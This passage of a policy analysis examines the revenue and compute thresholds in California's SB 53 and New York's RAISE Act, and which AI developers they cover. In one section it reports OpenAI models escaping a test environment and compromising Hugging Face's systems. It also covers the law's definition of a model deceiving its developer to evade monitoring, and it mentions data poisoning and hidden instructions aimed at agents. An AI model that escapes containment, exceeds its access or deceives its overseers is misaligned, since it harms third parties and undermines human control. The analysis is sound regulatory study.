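| Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | A transparency report giving the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps under the framework |
| Safety framework | None | A published framework, with a yearly review; the developer must publish material changes and its reasons within 30 days |
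| Models in internal use | None | Summaries of risk assessments, sent to the state every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
| Critical safety incidents | A report within 15 days in California or 72 hours in New York; within 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Same |
| Public statements | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management | The same rule for statements about compliance with the framework |
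| Employees (California) | No retaliation against safety staff who report serious dangers or violations | An anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who reported |
| Registration (New York) | None | A disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years, and a share of the oversight office's costs |
| Maximum civil penalty | None | $1 million per violation in California; in New York, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

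The basic transparency report resembles a product page, and a developer could complete it without testing the model for anything dangerous. Most of the demanding requirements are in the right-hand column. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* likewise finds that most of SB 53's obligations apply only to large frontier developers.

The framework, which takes the most work, must describe how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it handles the risk that a model used inside the company might get around its controls. The developer writes these rules but must comply with them, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't.

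Neither act imposes civil penalties on smaller frontier developers, but California's employment rules let a safety employee who suffers retaliation sue a frontier developer of any size. A court can order the company to stop retaliating and to pay the employee's legal fees. These rules also define catastrophic risk more broadly than the rest of SB 53, because they include risks from any foundation model. An employee who reports a danger from a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations can therefore be protected, provided the employer has also trained a frontier model.

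The penalties are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, California's maximum is 0.2 percent of a year's sales. New York adds $1,000 for each day that a company fails to file its disclosure statement. That clause applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without filing, but the act never defines the term. Presumably the drafters meant a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer. It is also unclear how the office will divide its costs among large frontier developers, who must pay "in pro rata shares". This could mean equal shares or shares in proportion to revenue.

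California may soon add duties that do not depend on revenue. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) includes a recommendation for state baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow. If the legislature adopted them, a developer's duties would depend much less on the revenue test than they do now.

### A lab that grows past $500 million

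Suppose an independent lab starts training a model in March 2026 and plans to use 3 × 10^26 operations. Its revenue is $200 million in 2025, $450 million in 2026, and $900 million in 2027.

| Date | What happens | Revenue that counts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Training begins | $200 million (2025) | Frontier developer in California |
| January 1, 2027 | The RAISE Act takes effect | $450 million (2026) | Frontier developer in both states |
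| Late July 2027 | Revenue for the year passes $500 million | $450 million (2026) | No change |
| January 1, 2028 | A new calendar year begins | $900 million (2027) | Large frontier developer in both states |

The lab stays in the lower tier for all of 2027, although by December its annualized revenue is almost twice the threshold. Faster growth would widen the gap. A developer that took in $499 million one year and $5 billion the next would have only the lower tier's duties throughout the second year.

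SB 1047 would have covered this lab's model from the start, since the training run would have cost about $417 million at the earlier example's price of $2 per chip-hour. A statement in a bill analysis for the California Legislature describes the companies SB 53 covers as "spending hundreds of millions of dollars" to train their models. That description fits this lab in 2026, but the spending does not affect its tier.

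The delay gives developers notice. If the lab earns its $900 million evenly over 2027, it will know by the end of July that it will enter the upper tier in January. But a company that finishes the year close to $500 million may not know until it closes its books some weeks into the new year, after the duties have begun. Neither law has a grace period, and New York prohibits a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. A company that expects to finish the year near $500 million would be wise to file early.

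If the lab releases a second frontier model in December 2027, it can publish the basic transparency report, but if it waits until January 2028, the report must also include summaries of the lab's risk assessments. The lab doesn't have to add those summaries for a model it has already released unless it substantially modifies that model, but its new framework must cover all its frontier models, including the old ones.

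If revenue falls to $400 million in 2028, the lab returns to the lower tier on January 1, 2029. It can then drop its framework and stop sending risk summaries, even if the same models are still in use. New York's disclosure statements run for two years, and the act has no procedure for a company that leaves the upper tier during that time.

### Where actual developers fall

A developer's status in 2026 depends on its 2025 revenue, because the test uses the previous year's figure. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft pass easily, since each takes in well over $100 billion a year. Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI lab, would pass even if it sold nothing itself, because the test counts affiliates' revenue and Alphabet is an affiliate. *What is California’s AI safety law?*, a commentary from Brookings, a Washington research institute, lists Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies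 SB 53 covers. It does not list xAI, but xAI belongs to the same group as the social network X, so X's advertising revenue counts toward xAI's total.

Compute is harder to establish than revenue, because developers rarely publish it and neither law requires them to, whether in a transparency report or in New York's disclosure statement. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* lists Anthropic, xAI and the labs within Google and Meta among the best-resourced frontier developers, but a company can have many chips without having used 10^26 operations on any one model.

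Outside estimates of training compute can be wrong by enough to put a model on the wrong side of the threshold, as appears to have happened with Anthropic's models. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote on its behalf in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, so it covers the stages that SB 53 counts. "Most" leaves room for exceptions, and one is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer. In a reply to the post, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded the threshold and that several Opus models did not. Nesov had earlier put the Opus 4 series at about 3 × 10^26 operations.

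Anthropic's spending is better documented, but it can't substitute for revenue figures because investors can fund it. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of that spending goes to serving customers and running experiments instead of training any particular model.

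Microsoft may not be covered, although it is on the Brookings list. It is covered only if it has trained, or begun to train, a model of its own using more than 10^26 operations. Hosting OpenAI's models does not make it a frontier developer, nor does its stake in OpenAI, which was about 27 percent after OpenAI's 2025 restructuring.

Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, is well funded but has little revenue. By the spring of 2025 it had raised about $3 billion without putting a product on sale. It has not disclosed its training compute, but if it has begun a training run above 10^26 operations, it is in the lower tier. Developers owe transparency reports only when they make a model available to others, and only large frontier developers have to report on risks from internal use. A lab with no revenue that uses its model only internally would therefore not have to tell anyone that the model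 existed unless a critical safety incident occurred.

Outsiders can at least roughly estimate the training compute of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Ordinary training takes about six operations per token of data for each active parameter, meaning each parameter the model uses to process a given token. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the highest-ranked open-weight model for cybersecurity in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in October 2026. If a model of this kind had 50 billion active parameters, it would need more than 330 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, while developers of open models have usually reported using tens of trillions. Reinforcement learning would add to the total, but the amount is hard to estimate from outside. On this estimate, Z.ai is probably not a frontier developer. If it is, it is probably in the lower tier, since it reported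 less than $50 million in revenue for 2024 and would have needed more than ten times that in 2025 to enter the upper tier.

The same arithmetic applies to IBM, which has more than $60 billion in annual revenue. Its Granite 3.0 model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 12 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 6 × 10^23 operations, less than 1 percent of the compute threshold. Unless IBM has trained a model with far more compute, it has no duties under either law.

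| Compute test | Revenue test | Duties | Developers that probably belong here in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | Met | Both tiers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI; Microsoft if one of its own models is large enough |
| Met | Not met | Lower tier only | Safe Superintelligence, if it has begun a run above 10^26 |
| Not met | Met | None | IBM |
| Not met | Not met | None | Z.ai; Safe Superintelligence, if it has not begun such a run |

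Every entry in the first two rows depends on an inference about compute. Outsiders can apply the revenue test much more easily than the compute test, at least for companies that publish accounts.

### How many companies the laws cover

Brookings puts the number of companies under SB 53 at "approximately five to eight". In the same paragraph, it claims that no current model meets the 10^26 threshold, which it places several orders of magnitude above existing training runs. The two statements can hardly both be right, since a company has duties under SB 53 only if it has trained or begun to train such a model. Brookings also describes the law as applying both to frontier models and to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, as though revenue alone were enough. Its count is best understood as the number of rich companies with serious AI labs. That may be close to the number of large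 frontier developers, but it leaves out the lower tier, which consists of frontier developers with less revenue.

The explainer *Landmark laws for AI transparency* gives a much lower figure of only three models above the thresholds, from developers such as OpenAI and xAI. These are models, not companies, and could come from as few as two developers. The explainer also describes fines of up to $10 million, ten times the maximum in the enacted law, so it seems to draw partly on an earlier draft. Still, it counts models that meet the compute test, and any count has to start with those. Its examples don't include Anthropic, which seems less odd now, given Kaplan's statement.

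The first row of the table above lists six companies, which is within the Brookings range, but the number could be lower if some of them have never exceeded 10^26 operations. More than a year after the governor signed SB 53, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, still lists which companies should be subject to such policies among the design choices California faces.

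New York will produce the first official list of large frontier developers, because its oversight office must publish the names of those that have filed disclosure statements. Frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue don't file, so their number will remain unknown.

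## Checking whether the financial test picks out dangerous models

New York's list will name companies that have large revenues and have trained at least one very large model. These companies will also be the most dangerous developers only if finances are a guide to danger. A financial test helps target risk only if it gives regulators information that they can't get from training compute.

### Why money might track risk

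Once a law counts the operations used to train a model, their price adds little information about how dangerous the model is. If chip prices double between two identical training runs, the second model is no more dangerous than the first. The simplest argument for a financial test is that money pays for compute, which makes models more capable, but that is a reason to count operations. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, puts the cost of training the most compute-intensive models at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), scaling up models took so much scarce hardware and energy that regulators could identify the companies doing it by tracking those resources.

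Revenue is more informative than cost because a developer usually earns more when more people use its models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes an AI system that serves hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies and handles billions of dollars of commerce a day. An attacker who planted harmful text in its training data, or hid instructions on web pages to trick AI agents, could make many systems fail at once, even if the model could not help anyone build a weapon.

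That danger is real, but these laws mostly don't address it. A faulty model could freeze payments across the country and cause $1 billion in damage without meeting SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers only a few kinds of dangerous behavior.

Money also pays for running models after training. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, do better with more computing time per question. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite an OpenAI researcher's claim that this approach was akin to a 100,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. They add that a developer can run hundreds of small models in parallel, and they see no reason to assume that such a system is less dangerous than one large model. A training-compute test doesn't count the computing used to run models, so a financial test could help. But revenue measures that computing only indirectly, since a developer can run just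 as many copies on chips rented with investors' money.

### Regulating developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly argue that a developer's conduct can matter more than the properties of any one model. They propose entity-based regulation, in which a company's characteristics determine whether the rules apply to it. American regulators already treat banks this way, and they think AI developers are more like banks than drug manufacturers. A failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a drug that has already shipped rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does.

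Some of their examples have little to do with a model's properties. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Other examples involve several models together. A developer's most capable model might be able to act on its own but lack dangerous knowledge of biology, while a weaker model has that knowledge. The two could be dangerous together even if neither is dangerous alone, and the weaker one might fall below any compute threshold.

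A financial trigger also doesn't give developers a reason to avoid testing their models for dangerous capabilities, whereas a law that applied only once tests revealed such capabilities would. A developer might try to stay under a spending threshold by dividing its spending among several companies, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that courts and regulators have dealt with similar tactics in banking and labor law. SB 53's affiliate rule is meant to prevent developers from dividing their revenue in the same way.

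The financial test they suggest measures spending on AI, whereas SB 53's measures revenue. Their sample language covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A start-up with no sales that spends $1.5 billion of investors' money a year would meet that test but fail SB 53's. A retailer with $80 billion in revenue and a $50 million AI budget would fail the spending test but meet the revenue test, so only the compute test would keep it out of SB 53's upper tier. Their argument therefore supports a test based on AI spending much more strongly than one that counts all of a corporate group's revenue.

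They also discuss combining a compute test with a spending test, and say that a partly model-based trigger could be a sensible intermediate step if the resulting duties covered the developer's activities as a whole. SB 53 has roughly this kind of trigger, but most of its duties concern only the developer's frontier models. The law uses the whole corporate group's revenue to identify a developer, then excludes any of that developer's models trained with 10^26 operations or fewer, an exclusion that became important in 2026.

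### When revenue and danger diverge

A revenue test can miss dangerous models because a model doesn't have to sell well to be dangerous. Suppose two labs each train a model with 5 × 10^26 operations, and both models can help a novice make a biological weapon. One lab sells access and takes in $2 billion a year. The other has raised $3 billion but has no product. SB 53 requires only the first lab to publish a safety framework, although the second may have weaker security and less experience with misuse.

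The link between revenue and use is weakest for open-weight models. Other companies can run as many copies as they can afford, and the developer may earn nothing from them. An open-weight model could therefore have millions of users while its developer's revenue remains far below $500 million. The developer also can't recall those copies if someone discovers a danger.

Z.ai comes close to this description, but the compute test would probably exclude it before revenue mattered. The revenue test itself would miss a dangerous developer only if that developer had trained a frontier model without earning much from it. Safe Superintelligence might be an example, but it hasn't disclosed enough to tell.

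Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that entity-based regulation could cover too little. If models well behind the frontier became able to help many people make biological weapons, regulating only the largest developers would not be enough, and they admit they have no "very good answer" for that case. A separate set of entity-based rules might work if only a few companies were developing such models. Otherwise, they favor investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. They doubt that strict limits on possessing models would work without close international cooperation.

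SB 53's drafters also saw this problem. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) analyzes a July draft that required the attorney general to tell the legislature promptly if developers with fewer resources, or well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk. The attorney general could propose a remedy, but extending the law to those developers would have required new legislation.

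### Newsom's argument about smaller models

Newsom's warning about a false sense of security was about small, specialized models, which are not the same as models from small companies. He also complained that the bill did not take into account whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or used sensitive data.

OpenAI's o1-mini, released the same month as the veto, already provided some evidence for the point about size. It did better at coding and mathematics than many larger models, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell short of SB 1047's thresholds. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both subjects. But these small models came from one of the richest AI companies, so a law that covered everything a large developer built would have included them, unlike a law that applied its thresholds to each model separately.

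A model trained only to design proteins might be dangerous, but it is too narrow to be a foundation model. The law Newsom signed in 2025 covers only foundation models, so it excludes such a model regardless of how much compute its developer used or how much revenue the developer has. SB 1047 had no such limit and could have covered a specialized model that met its compute and cost tests.

If Newsom was right, the compute test was as much at fault as the cost test, because deleting the $100 million requirement would still have left out every model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. His argument doesn't show that regulating large models is a mistake, since a state can start with those and add others later. It is strongest as a warning that legislators and the public may assume models a law doesn't cover are safe.

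### What the California Report recommended

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should govern advanced AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the group published in June, recommends choosing a threshold to suit the purpose of the rule and distinguishes thresholds by what each one measures.

| What the threshold measures | Examples | Conclusion in the California Report | Use in the state laws |
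|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees, revenue | Generic versions are "generally undesirable given the current AI landscape" | Revenue test |
| The resources used for a model | Training compute, monetary cost | Compute "should not be used alone"; monetary cost is hard to calibrate across developers | Compute test and SB 1047's cost test |
| The model's risks | Results on tests of hacking ability | Promising, but with practical problems | None |
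| The model's impact | Number of commercial users | Promising, but with practical problems | None |

The objection to developer-level thresholds is that they can miss small companies with influential and potentially risky models, and can cover huge companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. The report gives DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as an example of a small company that could be missed. It adds that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by some ordinary business measures, such as number of employees.

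This warning applies to annual revenue, a "customary" business measure that takes no account of how the AI industry works. But Bommasani and colleagues did not assess a revenue test paired with a compute test. Pairing them solves one of the two problems, because the compute test excludes a retailer that has large revenue but is only experimenting with AI. The pairing still misses a low-revenue company with a dangerous model, because requiring a second test can only remove developers from the upper tier.

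Their comment on monetary cost is brief, but the disagreements between price indexes under SB 1047's cost test support it. They consider training compute the most attractive resource measure. But models for different kinds of data need very different amounts of it, and it doesn't measure how widely people use a model. The shift toward using more compute when models answer makes these problems worse.

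Like Heim and Koessler, they conclude that compute may work best as an initial filter. SB 53 uses compute first, but its second step checks the developer's revenue, not its models' capabilities or use. Revenue partly reflects use, so the pairing is better than compute alone in that respect. However, the revenue test can't catch a capable model that the compute filter has missed.

Revenue does better on another of the report's criteria, whether outsiders can verify who is covered. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier New York AI law that let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them, and many then reported nothing. Public companies would find it harder to avoid a revenue threshold this way than a compute threshold, because their accounts show their revenue.

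### Anthropic's models below 10^26

Kaplan's December 2026 statement about the training compute of that year's Claude models is direct evidence about the compute test. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, posted about it the same day. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, some of the models below the threshold had advanced the frontier of AI capability, and some had used far less than 10^26 FLOPs. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

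Kaplan also published charts of how well Anthropic's models predict text, going back to the first Claude in 2023. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model.

Anthropic did not name the models below the threshold or publish a compute figure for any of them, and "most" could mean just over half or all but one. The statement also covers only released models, not the three internal ones. It is also unclear how much of the smaller models' ability comes from larger models. In the discussion that backslashN started, Vladimir Nesov speculates that Opus 4.8 may have gained some of its ability through distillation from Mythos, a larger model. If so, Opus 4.8's own compute understates the compute that contributed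 to it, and SB 53 has no rule that adds the larger model's training to the total.

The compute test was meant to identify the most capable models, but it no longer does so reliably if a developer can build them with fewer than 10^26 operations. Still, a model that advances the frontier is not necessarily capable of causing a catastrophe.

Anthropic probably remains a large frontier developer because of its biggest models, but it does not have to publish a transparency report when it releases a Claude model below the training-compute threshold. The National Law Review notes that these reports are required only for frontier models. Several other duties do not apply to such a model for the same reason.

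| Duty under SB 53 | What happens for a large frontier developer's model below 10^26 |
|---|---|
| Transparency report, including summaries of risk assessments | No duty |
| Safety framework | The developer needs one for its frontier models but can leave this model out |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | No duty |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Voluntary |
| No false statements about catastrophic risk | The ban covers risk from frontier models; false claims about following the framework remain illegal |
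| Protection for safety employees who report dangers | Still applies, because it covers risks from any foundation model |

Anthropic may publish safety information about these models, but the state can't penalize the company if it stops. The unreleased models could also fall outside the rules on internal use, depending on their compute.

The compute test failed here. Anthropic's revenue is far above $500 million, so the revenue test identified the company correctly, but it had no effect on models that were not frontier models. A test of total AI spending would have identified Anthropic too. The third-quarter spending that You reports would pay for about 50 training runs of 10^26 operations at October's price of $2.74 per H100-hour, and a small developer is unlikely to spend that much.

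SB 1047 would have missed the same models because it also required more than 10^26 operations. If meeting either its cost test or its compute test had been enough, the bill would have covered models trained with less compute in 2026. At the same H100 price and 40 percent of peak speed, a 16-bit run passes $100 million at about 5.3 × 10^25 operations, just over half the bill's compute threshold.

One company's disclosure is limited evidence about the whole industry. According to IT之家, Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors but can't see their figures. McCandlish nevertheless supports lowering the threshold to 10^25, which Anthropic expects would affect it more than most other developers.

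### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly, but California's position was that it did not meet the "reporting threshold" in SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

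That phrase could refer to the size of the models or the seriousness of the harm, but McCandlish's post indicates that it was the size. McCandlish wrote that California's review found the incident fell outside the law because of the compute threshold, although IT之家 presents this as McCandlish's own view. If the finding is correct, models that could break out of a test environment and into another company's systems took no more than 10^26 operations to train. The state presumably had to rely on OpenAI's figure for the training compute.

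A higher compute figure would probably not have made the incident reportable. Under SB 53, theft of a frontier model's parameters or loss of control of a frontier model is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the threshold is much higher. The last category covers a frontier model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior and must show materially increased catastrophic risk. The OpenAI incident might have met that definition if the models had deceived the company, but escaping a test environment is not necessarily deception.

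Both obstacles were introduced late in the drafting. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the July 2025 version made loss of control reportable if it caused "damage to rights in money or property", and the rule applied to any foundation model belonging to a covered developer. The compute test determined only which developers were covered. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later listed the exclusion of foundation models below the compute threshold among the changes that narrowed the bill. The table shows how different rules would have treated the incident, assuming the models took less than 10^26 operations to train unless otherwise noted.

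| Rules | Would OpenAI have had to report? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as enacted | No | The models were below the compute threshold |
| SB 53, with models above 10^26 | Probably not | No reported death or injury, and deception is uncertain |
| SB 53 without its revenue test | No | Neither obstacle depends on revenue |
| SB 53's July 2025 draft | Probably | It covered all of OpenAI's foundation models and included property damage |
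| SB 1047 | No | The models were not covered models |
| EU AI Act | Yes | The incident met the European reporting rules |

SB 1047 would not have applied to these models either, because it used the same compute threshold. This complicates a criticism by Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills and, according to Pho, thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047. That bill did define safety incidents more broadly than the later one. If a covered model acted on its own in ways no user had requested, that could have counted as an incident even if no one was injured, as long as it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

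OpenAI did notify the European Union's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the incident was reportable under the EU act but warn that future ones may not be. The EU reached this different result without a revenue test. Its act also has a lower compute threshold than California's and includes serious harm to property in its definition of a serious incident, so the different result cannot be attributed to compute alone.

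The compute test failed in this case, as it did in Anthropic's, but here the definition of an incident was a separate obstacle to reporting. Even with a lower compute threshold, the incident would probably have been unreportable under that definition. The revenue test did not exclude OpenAI, whose revenue is well above $500 million.

Neither case shows how often the revenue test would miss a dangerous developer, because both companies are rich. If a start-up with $40 million in revenue had been responsible for the July incident, the outcome under California law would have been the same, since every frontier developer has the same duty to report incidents. Revenue would have mattered if the start-up's models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations and had injured someone. The start-up would then have had to report the incident, but the state could not have fined it for failing to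 do so, and it would not have had to publish a plan for keeping its models under control.

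## Checking whether the financial test protects small firms

The revenue test would give that start-up real relief, but it can help only small firms that have begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations.

### Whom the revenue test spares

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of a training run of 10^25 operations at tens of millions of euros. At the same prices, a run of 10^26 would cost hundreds of millions. The 16-bit H100 run worked out earlier would cost $190 million at October 2026 prices, or about $95 million in 8-bit format. A company with annual revenue just under $500 million would spend 38 percent of it on the 16-bit run alone.

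The federal government expected a compute test alone to exclude small firms. In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring quarterly reports from developers of models above 10^26 operations and from owners of very large computing clusters. The law firm summary *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data*, from Paul, Weiss, reports that the bureau expected to cover no more than 15 companies, all "well-resourced technology companies". Adding a revenue test could have exempted only some of those 15.

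The companies that benefit are therefore mostly independent labs with large investments and low sales. Safe Superintelligence may be one.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo from a nonprofit that favored stricter European rules, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. If a law in 2023 had combined a threshold of 10^25 with SB 53's revenue test, OpenAI would have been in the lower tier when it released the most capable model in the world, because its 2022 revenue was reportedly well under $100 million. The memo lists Inflection, a start-up founded in 2022, as the only other developer that might have passed 10^25, and it would have been in the lower tier too.

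xAI shows how the affiliate rule can reverse that result. It was less than two years old and had little revenue of its own when it released Grok 3 in February 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the model took more than 10^26 operations. If SB 53 had been in force, xAI would probably still have been a large frontier developer, because Elon Musk also controlled X.

Anthropic's letter supporting SB 53, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprints, praises the bill for exempting smaller companies that are "less likely to develop powerful models". The compute test, not the revenue test, exempts those companies, since any company that the revenue test spares has already trained a very large model or started to.

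### What compliance costs

The California Senate's floor analysis of SB 53 includes cost estimates for the state but not for developers. The Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year after that, mostly on eight staff. In the same analysis, the bill's sponsors write that it would impose "no burden on smaller companies". This is true of companies without a frontier model, but not of frontier developers in the lower tier.

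Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, gives estimates of the time companies would need to comply with similar rules. The Commerce Department estimated that its proposed reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total, which is 333 hours each for 15 companies or 1,000 hours each if only five had to report. Trade groups including the US Chamber of Commerce called the total far too low. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to estimate a company's hours in the first year, and their answers ranged from 280 to 1,140.

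*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) used the same method on the RAISE Act before the legislature passed it. The Future Society instead based its estimate on salaries, interviews and the cost of audits in other industries. It assumed that a developer of a 10^26 model would assign five people to extra internal testing for more than five months. It then added the costs of an outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality-management system, for a total of about €1.4 million.

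The table compares these figures with the $190 million training run, assuming an hour of work costs $200 and €1.4 million is about $1.5 million.

| Source of the estimate | Rules | Cost to one developer | Share of a $190 million run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, cited by Rinehart | Proposed federal reports | 333 hours a year | 0.04 percent |
| Chatbots, asked by Rinehart | Proposed federal reports | 280 to 1,140 hours in the first year | 0.03 to 0.12 percent |
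| Chatbots, asked by Rinehart | RAISE Act before passage | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year; 280 to 1,600 a year after that | 0.1 to 0.3 percent in the first year |
| The Future Society | Draft EU rules of June 2023 | €1.4 million per model | 0.8 percent |

The Future Society's own figure is lower, at 0.07 percent, because it compares the cost of compliance with the roughly €2 billion needed to buy the chips and other equipment and pay the staff. Renting the equipment costs much less, so compliance is a larger share of the total, but still under 1 percent. The Future Society, which wanted stricter rules, estimated higher compliance costs than Rinehart, who opposed the RAISE Act.

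None of these figures is a good estimate for SB 53. The chatbots' estimates were guesses based on a version of the RAISE Act that the legislature has since replaced. The draft EU rules required more testing than either state does. Rinehart also cites a 2018 federal audit that found one official estimate of paperwork burden too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce argues against state AI laws using a figure of nearly $16,000 a year per small business, but that figure comes from California's privacy and cybersecurity rules and has no bearing on frontier models.

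The revenue test saves a developer the difference in cost between the two tiers, but there is no good estimate of that difference. An estimate would have to include more than staff hours. A lab with 40 employees might have to take its only security specialist off other work, and publishing a framework creates legal risk because the state can penalize a large developer for not following it. Even so, the duties would have to cost more than ten times The Future Society's estimate to reach a tenth of the value of the training run. A lab that can raise the money for the run can therefore very probably pay to comply.

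A better case for the revenue test is that compliance costs are largely fixed, so without the test, the same rules would take a larger share of a new competitor's revenue than of an established company's. The Future Society estimates that these costs are only about 40 percent lower for a model trained with a hundredth of the compute. A cost of $1.5 million is 3.75 percent of revenue for a lab that takes in $40 million a year, 0.3 percent for one that takes in $500 million, and a negligible share for the largest companies.

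### Start-ups and open-source developers under SB 1047

Many of the objections to SB 1047 came from companies that would never have trained a covered model but worried about losing access to models that larger companies released. Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* argued that adding the $100 million cost test in July 2024 changed little, because developers of large open models would still have to prevent dangerous modifications by other people, which would make such models hard to develop or use in California. It also warned that developers risked criminal liability for signing a safety statement based on an ambiguous definition of critical harm, and predicted that they would leave the state.

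The bill's supporters replied that its dollar minimums for training and fine-tuning, which no agency could lower, protected nearly everyone. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, explains that only some whistleblower protections and the rules for large computing clusters applied to anyone below those minimums. The guide also explains that the shutdown requirement applied only to copies the developer controlled, in response to the claim that open-source developers could not comply because they cannot turn off copies on other people's computers.

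Legislators dealt with some of the other complaints in August. According to Calvin, they removed the penalty of perjury and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar duty to take reasonable care. After feedback from start-ups and larger companies, they also dropped a requirement for developers and cloud providers to publish uniform prices.

These changes did not fully answer the objection about access. According to thezvi, the bill kept the original developer responsible for a copy that someone else fine-tuned for less than $10 million. A start-up that spent $50,000 adapting an open model from Meta would have had no duties, but Meta would have had to consider what thousands of such start-ups might do. If Meta had responded by keeping its next model closed, the start-up would have lost the model it depended on. No dollar minimum for fine-tuners could have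 prevented that. Whether Meta would have done so is unknown, because Newsom vetoed the bill.

Large companies opposed the bill as well. Jackson's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* lists OpenAI, Meta and Google among the bill's public critics, along with Hugging Face. The large companies' opposition suggests that they did not expect the bill to protect them from smaller competitors.

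In New York, the American Innovators Network's industry campaign *Protect New York's Tech Economy* warned more broadly that the RAISE Act would "crush small startups with compliance burdens". The text that passed in June 2025 imposed duties only on companies that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, so the claim is hard to defend as a description of direct costs.

### Indirect costs and benefits for smaller firms

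SB 53 mostly avoids the open-source problem because it doesn't require developers to prevent modifications or to be able to shut models down. Three trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, still asked legislators to state that a developer has no duties for a model that an unaffiliated company has substantially modified. The enacted text partly meets that request, since later training counts toward the 10^26-operation threshold only if the developer does it.

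Companies that use or fine-tune a frontier model have no duties under SB 53, but their customers and investors may ask for similar documents. Brookings expects transparency reports and risk assessments to become normal in procurement, fundraising and acquisitions. Some venture capital investors told its researchers or said publicly that these indirect expectations could raise costs for the companies they fund, though Brookings doesn't say by how much. Other investors see good governance as a sign of maturity. Smaller firms could also benefit, because they can read large developers' published safety information before choosing which model to build on.

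The same three trade groups objected to the revenue test itself. They wanted SB 53 to focus on "model risk, not developer size", and cited the California Report's warning about small companies such as DeepSeek. Some of their largest members would benefit if smaller competitors had the same duties. The groups also overlooked the duties that developers in the lower tier already have.

### Bunching below a threshold

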